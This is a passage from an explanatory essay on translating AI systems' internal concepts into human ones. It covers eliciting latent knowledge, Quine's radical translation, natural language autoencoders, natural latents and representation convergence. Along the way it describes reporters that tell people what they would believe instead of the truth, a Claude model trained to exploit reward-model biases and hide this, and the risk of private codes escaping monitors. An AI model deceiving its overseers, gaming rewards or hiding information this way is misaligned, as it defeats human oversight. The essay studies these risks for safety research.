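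Developers could also penalise complicated reporters. This could favour a direct translator, which only has to locate a few concepts, over a human simulator, which has to contain a whole model of how people think. But the translator gets more complicated as the predictor's concepts get further from human ones, while the model of a person stays the same size, so the penalty could end up favouring the simulator. Christiano and colleagues think penalising slow reporters is more promising, because a direct translator can reuse computation the predictor has already done. They could not rule out that this would work with the right training data.

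These worst-case arguments show that training could produce a human simulator, but not how often it would. The report also deals only with clear-cut questions, like whether the diamond has left the room. It treats a system that thinks in terms of atoms or vibrating strings as less worrying than one whose representations a person wouldn't recognise as concepts at all.

### Two models of one world

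Christiano has also described the problem formally. The person's model consists of a set *S* of possible histories of the world, a probability *P* for each, and a rule *O* that gives the video each history would produce. The machine has its own *S*′, *P*′ and *O*′, and the two models have only the videos in common. A question such as "How many objects are in the bag?" has a meaning in the person's model, so to answer it the machine has to translate one of its own histories, *s*′, into one of the person's.

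The intended way is a map *c* that turns *s*′ directly into the matching human history. The indirect way is to work out the video that *s*′ would produce and then infer what a person would conclude from it:

*c*\*(*s*′) = *P*(*s* | *O*(*s*) = *O*′(*s*′)).

Suppose the person thinks in terms of solid objects, while the machine represents only small parts that can gradually join and separate. The bag contains eight lumps of dough in a row. The machine represents how firmly each lump sticks to the next, on a scale from 0 to 1, as 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.3, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9. To count objects, *c* needs a rule for when two parts belong together. For parts in a row, the count is

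objects = parts − bonds above the threshold.

The bag contains 8 − 6 = 2 objects with a threshold of 0.5, and 8 − 7 = 1 with a threshold of 0.2. For marbles or apples, nearly every bond is close to 0 or 1, so both thresholds give the same count. People's answers about them therefore can't show which threshold the machine should use for dough.

The indirect route doesn't need a threshold, because it predicts what a person would say about the video. For the dough, that may be the better answer, since "object" is the person's concept. But the route fails when the video is misleading. Suppose someone covers the lens with a photograph of three apples in a bag. The machine represents the photograph and three real apples as different histories, but both produce the same video. If the person thinks such a trick is 10,000 times less likely than real apples, *c*\* maps both histories to near-certainty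 that there are three apples in the bag.

A reporter needs a description of *P* and *O* to use the indirect route, and a description of *c* to use the intended route. Christiano feared, though not confidently, that the description of *c* could be longer, in which case training might favour the indirect route.

Even a correct *c* omits things that people have no concept for. If the machine models bacteria and the person has no such concept, *c* omits the bacteria, and the person sees Alice start coughing for no apparent reason. A plan could depend on what *c* omits. Christiano first considered this a severe problem but later came to the more optimistic view that events people can't understand harm them only through consequences they can understand. For example, a plan might use microscopic machines that slightly bias people's decisions. The system might be unable to explain the machines, but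 it could still report that the decisions will all be biased in the same direction. If Christiano is right, people mostly need a reliable translation into the concepts they already have. That still requires a system that can foresee such consequences and a reporter that doesn't just repeat what people would believe.

### Translation without a bilingual

Philosophers have considered a similar problem with human languages. In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagined a linguist learning an unknown language with no dictionary or interpreter, a task he called *radical translation*. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but the word could also mean attached parts of a rabbit or a brief stage in a rabbit's life, since both are present whenever a rabbit is. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts.

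Asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one can't settle whether "gavagai" means "rabbit" or "rabbit part", because the linguist also has to translate the word for "same", which might mean "part of the same animal as". The linguist can make either reading fit the speakers' answers by changing how such words are translated. Quine concluded that two translation manuals could fit everything the speakers would ever say and still disagree, with no fact about which is correct, a thesis known as the *indeterminacy of translation*. Gareth Evans objected in 1975 that the way words combine narrows the choice. A brown rabbit can have a white foot, so speakers who mean "rabbit part" should sometimes agree to "white gavagai" where speakers who mean "rabbit" would not.

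The two reporters in the vault also fit all the available answers, but their question has a right answer that people lack the evidence to know. The diamond is either there or not, and someone who opened the vault would find out. The dough is closer to what Quine had in mind, because nothing about it settles whether it is one object or two. Quine's thesis is therefore a reason not to expect a single correct translation between a machine's concepts and human ones, but it doesn't make the human simulator's answer about the diamond acceptable.

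Donald Davidson pointed out in "Radical Interpretation" (1973) that an interpreter has to work out what speakers mean and what they believe at the same time. A sentence someone utters in the rain might mean "it is raining", or it might mean "it is sunny" and the speaker is mistaken. To get started, the interpreter has to assume that speakers are mostly right and consistent by the interpreter's own standards, which is called the *principle of charity*.

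Charity is a sensible way to start with a machine too, since a system that predicts the world well must represent much of it correctly. But it's risky where the machine has information that its interpreters lack. People who see the perfect video believe the diamond is safe, so a translation chosen to make the machine agree with them would attribute the same belief to it. Davidson thought interpreters should allow for errors they can explain rather than always maximise agreement, but in the vault the interpreters are the ones who are mistaken, and they don't know it.

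In "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974), Davidson argued against the idea that some creatures might think in terms that nobody could translate into ours. If we could translate nothing they said, we would have no good reason to think they were speaking at all. We can make sense of a partial failure of translation, but only because we have translated much else. His argument counts against sweeping claims that machines' concepts are beyond human understanding. It leaves room for small gaps, and one could be enough for people to miss the theft of a diamond that an AI system is guarding.

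The comparison with language fails in several ways. Davidson's argument is about speakers, whereas AlphaZero's wins at chess show that it represents something useful, whether or not anyone can say what. A linguist can also become bilingual by living among the speakers, as children do, but nobody can learn a network's internal activity that way.

Researchers can record all of a network's activity, rerun it from exactly the same state and change one feature at a time, none of which a linguist can do to a speaker. If changing a feature alters a model's count of the animals in a scene but not its count of their ears, "rabbit" is a better reading of that feature than "rabbit part". Such evidence would rule out many bad translations, but a follower of Quine could accept it and still deny that it settles the meaning, because Quine held that even all the physical facts would leave translation open.

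### Teaching people what AlphaZero knows

AlphaZero learned chess without human games, so nobody could have given it labels for its concepts. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an early version of the chess study described above, distinguishes what people represent (*H*) from what the machine represents (*M*). Most research on explaining AI looks at the overlap, but Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that are in *M* and not in *H*.

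They define a concept as a unit of knowledge, which means that it should help with a task and contain nothing irrelevant. To find one, they searched AlphaZero's activity for the vector **v** that solves

minimise |*v*₁| + |*v*₂| + … + |*v*ₙ|, subject to the concept's constraints.

The constraints require **v** to pick out a given plan, and minimising the sum pushes most of the numbers in **v** to zero. The method uses both AlphaZero's network and its search through possible moves, because a plan may become visible only over several moves.

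The researchers then used two filters to remove most of the unsuitable candidates. To check that a concept was teachable, they tested whether it helped another AI agent that didn't already have it. To check that it was new, they kept only vectors containing information present in AlphaZero's games and absent from human games. They turned the remaining concepts into chess puzzles for the four grandmasters.

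Practice may explain some of the grandmasters' improvement at finding AlphaZero's moves, since the study had only four players and compared their results before and after training. A player can also find the right move for a different reason than AlphaZero, so the grandmasters, like Quine's linguist, may have learned a concept that matches AlphaZero's on the puzzles but differs elsewhere.

Many of the concepts combined familiar chess ideas in ways that broke the usual human principles. Schut and colleagues suspect that players learn early which ideas belong in which positions, while AlphaZero has no such prior associations. If so, people could fill most of these gaps from what they already knew, which may be why examples were enough. Chess also makes a translation unusually easy to test, because a strong program can show whether a move is good. A doctor who learns a new concept from a diagnostic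 system may have to wait years to find out whether it helps patients.

### Noticing that a concept is missing

While Schut and colleagues started from AlphaZero's activity, *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) starts from contradictions among the concepts people already use. It gives the example of a traveller who thinks the Earth is flat and navigates by distance to the North and South Poles. The traveller expects one distance to rise as the other falls, but diving into the ocean reduces both. The two distances don't make sense together without the missing concept of depth.

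To detect such cases, Parisini and colleagues measure how similar two concepts are inside a model, from −1 (opposed) to 1 (aligned). Let *Z* be the similarity between two human concepts, and let *S*₁ and *S*₂ be their similarities to a feature that the model learned by itself. The three are *frustrated* if

sign(*Z*) ≠ sign(*S*₁ × *S*₂).

Suppose the two distances have a similarity of −0.8, and depth has similarities of −0.6 and −0.5 to them. The product of depth's two similarities is +0.30, so depth pushes the two distances in the same direction although they are supposed to be opposites. The three are therefore frustrated, with a strength of 0.30.

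The measure gives more weight to directions that affect the model's answer. In 50 simulations of the traveller's world, this weighted score was higher on a round Earth than on a flat one, while an unweighted score showed no clear difference. The weights have to come from many inputs. With a single input, only one direction affects the answer, so the signs always match and the test can't detect anything.

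Frustration also made people's concepts less useful. In 600 simulated datasets, models restricted to the human concepts were less accurate when a hidden concept contradicted the known ones than when it reinforced them. Unrestricted models did about equally well in both cases, so the task itself was no harder.

The tests on real data are less convincing. In one, a model had to detect sarcasm in news headlines using positive and negative sentiment, without a concept for the sentiment's intensity. In the other, a model had to tell gulls from terns without a concept for a solid wing pattern. Adding the missing concept reduced the frustration in both cases, but the results were barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.0488). Parisini and colleagues also already knew what each missing concept was, and people have ordinary words for both. Nobody has yet used the method to find a concept that people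 lacked. If it did flag one, it would give them a direction in the model's activity that they would still have to interpret.

### Turning internal activity into text

Other researchers try to get a description in words. *LatentQA* trains a language model to answer open-ended questions about another model's activity. This training needs examples with known answers, so researchers must already know what the activity in those examples contains. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved "lens" that reads intermediate steps of a model's reasoning from its middle layers. Its output is a set of tokens, so a concept with no word could appear only as several related tokens.

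Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for known answers. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, turns a list of numbers from a middle layer into a few short paragraphs. Another copy, the reconstructor, tries to recover the numbers from the text alone. The two train together to make the recovered numbers match the originals. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* explains that the design is indirect because nobody knows what the numbers encode, so nobody can grade the description directly.

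The researchers measure success as

share explained = 1 − (average squared error ÷ average squared distance from the mean).

Always guessing the mean scores 0 and perfect recovery scores 1. The method reached 0.6 to 0.8.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 once answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began and suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. The team looked for a cause and found faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

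Recovering the numbers from the text is a kind of back-translation test, so, as with "brother" and *namdongsaeng*, it's bad at catching information that the translation adds, because the reconstructor can ignore an invented detail. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions, deleting true claims hurt the recovery more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual errors. The descriptions contained many false claims about the text the model had read, and further training didn't reduce them. Given a passage on Korean historical records, for instance, the verbalizer named a source that the passage never mentions.

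The two copies could also develop a private code, in which the text means one thing to the reconstructor and another to a human reader. To test for this, the team paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. Recovery got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text. In some early experiments without preliminary training on readable summaries, the text became gibberish even as recovery improved.

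A concept that people lack could be part of the 20% to 40% that the descriptions don't explain. The score can't show whether this remainder contains such concepts, familiar ones that the verbalizer described imprecisely, or noise. The verbalizer might also use the nearest familiar word, as translators do when they choose a general term or a cultural substitute. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that models can't put some of their information into words.

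Developers increasingly need such tools. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people learn less by reading it. Anthropic's interpretability team has therefore shifted from trying to explain networks completely to work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Turning activity into text is proving tractable, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on it. But the team thinks these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

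### How to catch a fluent mistake

Readers can't detect a wrong description from its style, since the verbalizer writes true and false claims equally fluently. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust a claim more if it concerns the general theme and keeps appearing at neighbouring tokens. This check helps catch random inventions, but a human simulator would pass it easily because it makes the same mistake every time.

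A stronger check is to change the description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme, the descriptions suggested that it planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", changed related words to match, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the model's activity. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house", but only in about half the attempts. In another test, the system prompt offered a reward for even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model choose odd numbers more often. This is better evidence than the rhyme test that the description had captured something the model was using, because the edited text didn't name the new answer.

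A translation can pass this check and still be incomplete. "Rabbit" may cover only part of what the model represents and leave out something that matters in another situation.

Researchers can also compare answers across similar cases. In ten versions of the vault theft, for example, the screen in front of the camera might range from obviously crooked to perfect. The diamond is gone in all ten, so a direct translator answers "no" every time. A human simulator might answer "no" in the first six and "yes" in the last four. That switch is suspicious because the diamond is missing in both the sixth version and the seventh. Christiano and colleagues considered penalising such inconsistencies in training, but a reporter could learn to give consistent false answers. The comparison may therefore work better as a test that developers never train on.

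Another option is to train a model to hide something and see whether the tool finds it. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed biases in the program that scored its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. AI agents that investigated this model with the verbalizer could identify the underlying cause without seeing the model's training data. The result depended on which layer they read. At a later layer, the descriptions often mentioned particular biases but not the idea that connected them, so a reader could miss that idea even if everything in the description was true.

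A tool that passes all these tests may stop working later. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* raises the possibility that a system could suddenly form new concepts that break a working translator. Developers would then have to repeat the tests as the system learned.

The planted secret also had an easy description in English. To test the harder case, researchers could train a model to sort pictures by an artificial rule that has no ordinary name and never appears in its training text. They would then ask people to sort new pictures using the verbalizer's description of the rule. If the description named the nearest familiar property instead, people would do well on typical pictures and fail on those where the property and the rule give different answers. The researchers would know the right answers, which they wouldn't for a concept the model had formed by itself.

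## Do different learners arrive at the same concepts?

People will need such tools less if AI systems mostly learn human concepts anyway. John Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis* is that they often will, because the structure of the world favours some concepts over others. A container of gas holds far too many molecules for anyone to track, but its temperature summarises nearly all the information that one part of the gas provides about a distant part. Any learner that has to predict one part from a distant one, even a learner very different from a human brain, would benefit from a concept of temperature.

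If the hypothesis is right, solving the pointers problem mostly means finding concepts the system already has. Otherwise, the system may contain nothing that corresponds to what people care about.

### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) turn part of this idea into a theorem. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who observe the same two parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂, and each explain the observations with their own latent variables. A variable Λ is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions.

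One condition is *mediation*. Once an agent knows Λ, looking at one part gives no further information about the other:

*P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) × *P*(*X*₂ | Λ).

The other is *redundancy*, which means that each part alone is nearly enough to determine Λ:

*H*(Λ | *X*₁) ≤ ε and *H*(Λ | *X*₂) ≤ ε,

where *H* is the remaining uncertainty in bits and ε is a small number.

The bias of a coin comes close to meeting both. Suppose someone flips a bent coin 1,000 times, and *X*₁ and *X*₂ are the first and last 500 flips. If the first half contains 310 heads, a sensible guess for the second half is also about 310. But someone who already knows that the coin lands heads 60% of the time will expect 300, whatever happened in the first half. The bias therefore mediates between the halves. Each half also reveals the bias, with a typical error of

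√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.02.

Grouping the flips matters because a single flip reveals very little about the bias. Even 500 flips reveal only its first digit or two, so the fit isn't perfect. Rounding the bias to one digit improves redundancy but weakens mediation, because the first half of the flips could still show whether a coin listed as 0.6 is nearer to 0.56 or 0.64.

Many useful concepts meet only one of the conditions. In a picture of a bicycle, almost any small patch of the frame shows the frame's colour, so the colour is redundant. But it doesn't mediate, because the patches also share the same lighting. Two parents' genes explain much of why their children have similar heights, so the genes roughly mediate, but they aren't redundant, because nobody could work them out from one child's height.

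### Why the concept translates

The theorem is that if Alice's variable is a natural latent, it's a function of any variable Bob could use that satisfies mediation. Anyone who knew the value of Bob's variable and the right rule could calculate Alice's. When the conditions hold exactly, the reasoning is short:

1. By redundancy, *X*₁ alone gives the value of Alice's variable, and so does *X*₂ alone. The two calculations always agree.
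2. Now fix the value of Bob's variable. By mediation, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are then independent, so the results of the two calculations are independent as well.
3. Two independent results that always agree can't vary. If each were 0 half the time and 1 half the time, they would disagree half the time.
4. So for each value of Bob's variable, Alice's variable has only one possible value.

Bob might think of the coin as having a hidden metal weight with a certain mass and position. These determine the bias, so Alice's concept translates into Bob's terms. Bob's concept doesn't translate into Alice's, because many different weights would produce the same bias. If both agents use natural latents, each can calculate the other's.

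Natural latents are also the only variables with this guarantee. Bob could use *X*₁ itself as his latent variable, because *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent once *X*₁ is known. Alice's variable would then have to be a function of *X*₁. Bob could equally use *X*₂, so Alice's variable has to be a function of each, which is the redundancy condition.

The result still holds approximately when the errors are small. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of Carol, who flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same again. The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. In general, the uncertainty after translation is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error, which here is 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Someone who knew only the coin's bias could therefore nearly always name the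 majority correctly.

### Where the conditions fail

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob divide their observations into the same parts and assign the same probabilities to what they will see, though they may disagree about other observations. This assumption fails when an AI system predicts better than people do, which is often why it is useful. It also fails for someone who wants ghosts to be happy, because that person expects to see things that a better model doesn't predict.

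A natural latent may not exist. Even when a translation exists, the theorem doesn't give a method for finding it or guarantee that it's simple enough to use.

Moral concepts such as fairness are a hard case. If someone jumps a queue, nearly any bystander will call it unfair, so one person's reaction is enough to reveal the shared rule. But suppose a town's residents are asked how to divide a dead parent's estate, and half favour equal shares, 30% would give more to the poorer child, and 20% would give more to the child who cared for the parent. The residents have no common standard that one person's answer could reveal.

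The proportions are close to a natural latent, since any 500 randomly chosen residents would give roughly the same ones. An AI system could easily learn them. But someone who asks the system to divide an estate fairly wants to know which division is fair, and a summary of local opinion doesn't determine that.

The theorem also concerns what agents *can* translate, whereas the natural abstraction hypothesis concerns which concepts they will form. Wentworth and Lorell give two plausible reasons to expect natural latents in practice, though neither is part of the proof. A system with limited capacity should prefer the smallest variable that links the parts, and a system that must handle missing inputs should prefer a variable it can read from any of the inputs.

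### Measuring similarity between networks

Other research compares the internal activity of trained networks. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow and learn more tasks. The name refers to Plato's prisoners, who see only shadows of real things on a cave wall.

They compared image models with language models on 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures that the image model represented most similarly. They did the same for the captions with the language model, then counted the overlap:

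score = number of neighbours on both lists ÷ 10.

Better language models had higher average scores, but the highest was only about 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten, compared with 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

Their explanation starts from how often things occur together. Some common training methods make the similarity of two items *a* and *b* approach

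log [*P*(*a*, *b*) ÷ (*P*(*a*) × *P*(*b*))],

plus a constant. If two things each appear in 1% of scenes and appear together in 0.1%, the ratio is 0.001 ÷ 0.0001 = 10. It's the same whether a camera or a writer recorded the scenes, provided the record leaves nothing out. But records do leave things out. No picture fully conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", and no caption conveys everything about a total eclipse.

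Some later results support convergence. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, translated text embeddings from one model to another without any matched pairs to learn from. This would hardly be possible if the models arranged texts in unrelated ways. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) extends the approach to models for different kinds of data. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", though it finds no agreement on what the models are converging to.

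### Objections to the scores

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that larger networks can get higher similarity scores even when their representations are unrelated. One cause is that their representations are longer lists of numbers, which produce more accidental similarity on some measures. Another is that researchers usually report only the best-matching pair of layers. A model with 32 layers and one with 24 have 768 pairs, so the best one may score well by chance.

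To correct for this, they shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and recalculated the score many times. If τ is the score that only about 5% of the shuffled versions exceed, then

corrected score = (score − τ) ÷ (1 − τ),

or 0 if the score is below τ. A score of 0.40 with a τ of 0.25 becomes 0.15 ÷ 0.75 = 0.20.

The correction mattered most for measures that compare the whole pattern of similarities. For one of these, *centred kernel alignment*, the correlation between the score and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while for the count of shared neighbours it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree on which items are close together, but not on the distances between them.

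In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue that even the agreement on neighbours is coarse. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 pictures are the nearest 1%, and in such a small collection the nearest picture may not be very similar. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million, the average overlap between an image model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of image models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections, so high agreement was possible. When they counted the nearest 1% instead of the nearest ten, the agreement between image and language models remained stable.

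With more pictures to choose from, an image model might match a photograph of a car with one of another car in the same pose, while a language model might match its caption with one about the same make of car. Both choices are reasonable, and both fit the theory of natural latents if we treat the picture and its caption as the two parts. Both parts may show that the subject is a car, but the caption rarely gives its pose, so the pose isn't redundant across the two.

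It's less clear whether language models still become more similar to image models as they improve. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that this trend levelled off when they measured ability with reasoning tests. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, 2026) found that it continues for newer models if the captions are clean and informative. Captions could well explain part of the disagreement. According to *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026), language models differ in how consistently they represent different captions of the same scene, and correcting for this changes which models appear most similar to image models. But Herbst and colleagues found that image and language models agree with each other far less than two models of the same kind do, and Koepke and colleagues found that lengthening captions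 beyond 100 to 250 words brought little further improvement.

*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that language models agree strongly on the overall pattern and less on close neighbours, roughly the reverse of what Gröger and colleagues found for images and text. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models were more alike than trained ones, with similarity scores of 0.864 and 0.612. Some of the similarity must therefore come from the networks' common design rather than from anything they learned about the world.

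Similar structure doesn't guarantee that two models represent the same thing, an objection that *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) develops. If wolves usually stand in snow in the training photographs, two image models could group the same pictures together because both respond to the snow.

For alignment, it matters whether machines' concepts resemble people's, not whether they resemble each other's. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that image and language models share subtle distinctions that match human judgments. But people wrote the text and took most of the photographs used to train these models, so the models could pick up human concepts from this material even if a learner with different senses and needs would form others.

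### A model that predicts orbits

Physics provides a test in which the right concepts are known. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a model with 109 million weights on the movements of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted new orbits almost perfectly, accounting for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. They then tested whether it had learned Newton's law of gravity,

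*F* = *G* × *m*₁ × *m*₂ ÷ *r*²,

where *F* is the force between two bodies, *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant.

The researchers trained the model further on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest badly. They also trained it on forces from thousands of other solar systems and had a program search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × *m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When they gave a simple prediction method the true masses, positions and speeds, the same search found Newton's law all five times.

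A search for a formula will fit the errors in bad predictions, and those errors differ between samples, so finding five formulas doesn't show that the model contained five laws. A broader test by Vafa and colleagues is more convincing. They trained copies of the model on 100 small invented tasks whose answers depended in a simple way on the planets' masses, relative positions and speeds. The copies often gave similar answers for planets in very different states and different answers for planets in similar ones. Whatever the model used to predict orbits, it didn't readily use Newton's quantities for these other tasks.

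Models trained on Othello games had a related weakness. They tended to treat two different boards as alike if both allowed the same next moves. When one model had to reconstruct the board, it often misplaced pieces but still got the set of legal moves right. Its training had rewarded legal moves, and it had kept roughly the distinctions it needed to make them.

Three general-purpose models of the time, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also did poorly on a small version of the force test. Their training data certainly included Newton's law, but the prompt didn't identify the numbers as forces. Their failure is therefore better evidence about whether they can apply the concept than about whether they have it.

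Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that small design changes affect which concepts such a model learns. The original model had cut space into 7,000 strips per direction and had to learn from scratch which strips were next to each other, which it did only roughly. Liu and colleagues gave their models exact coordinates and added noise to the training data so that small errors wouldn't build up. They then varied how many past positions the model could see, and measured how well a simple probe could read two kinds of quantity from its activity, with 1 being perfect:

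| Positions visible | Forces | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With a short memory, the model represented forces, as Newton did. With a long memory, it fitted an ellipse to the whole path, as Kepler had before Newton, and its predictions were more accurate. So learners with nearly the same design can form different concepts from the same data, and the more accurate learner doesn't always have the deeper theory.

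But these concepts do translate. In units where the star's pull has strength 1, a planet at distance *r* with speed *v* follows an ellipse of length 2*a*, where

1 ÷ *a* = 2 ÷ *r* − *v*².

For *r* = 1 and *v* = 1.1, this gives 1 ÷ *a* = 0.79, so *a* is about 1.27. The theorem leads us to expect this, because we can work out the ellipse and the planet's timing along it from either an early or a late stretch of the orbit. Any model that fully explains the connection between the two stretches therefore has to contain that information.

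The translation might fail outside the training data. If a second star passed nearby, the orbit would no longer be an ellipse, but the planet would still respond to forces. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a model based on forces would cope with truly unfamiliar situations.

### Wentworth and Yudkowsky

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI alignment research, expects much less overlap between human and machine concepts than Wentworth does. In 2024, Wentworth suggested that this one disagreement could explain much of why their views on AI risk differ. If natural abstraction failed, Wentworth would share much of Yudkowsky's pessimism.

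Yudkowsky's reply narrowed the disagreement. He thinks an AI system might well have a recognisable concept of an electron, because electrons are part of the world it has to predict. He expects larger differences in concepts about actions, and the largest in concepts that depend on the thinker's own mind. For example, "easy to understand" refers partly to human effort, and a machine may have nothing like effort. He thinks human values and the willingness to accept correction are largely concepts of this kind.

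In an extreme case, a system with enough computing power could predict everything by simulating quantum fields, including whether a person would approve of a plan, without any concept of a person. It can be right every time as long as someone is there to approve or object. When nobody is there, "what a person would approve of" refers to whatever stand-in the system learned in training, which may no longer match anything people want.

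One reply is that the system would still have to extract people's opinions from the simulation, and training on human writing would give it constant practice at this. Developers could also test it on new examples, but only where someone knows the right answer, and the worry is about cases where nobody does. A better reply may be that no real computer could run such a simulation. A real system has to summarise, and the argument for natural latents is about which summaries are worth keeping.

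The two views call for different evidence. To test Wentworth's, researchers could identify a natural latent in some data and check whether separately trained networks all represent it in a form that a simple probe can read and the networks themselves use. If capable networks repeatedly lacked such a representation, that would count against his view, even if a complicated calculation could extract the same information from them.

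Yudkowsky's view already allows for AI systems to learn concepts of trees or temperature, so finding them would do little to change it. Finding a concept of fairness in a language model would be more relevant, but the model learned from human text and had to predict how people use the word. The evidence would be stronger if the concept kept matching people's considered judgments in situations unlike any in the text.

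AlphaZero learned without human games, so it did not copy its chess concepts from people. The overlap between its concepts and human ones is good evidence for Wentworth's view. But chess has no counterpart to fairness or effort, so the overlap provides little evidence about the concepts on which the two disagree most.
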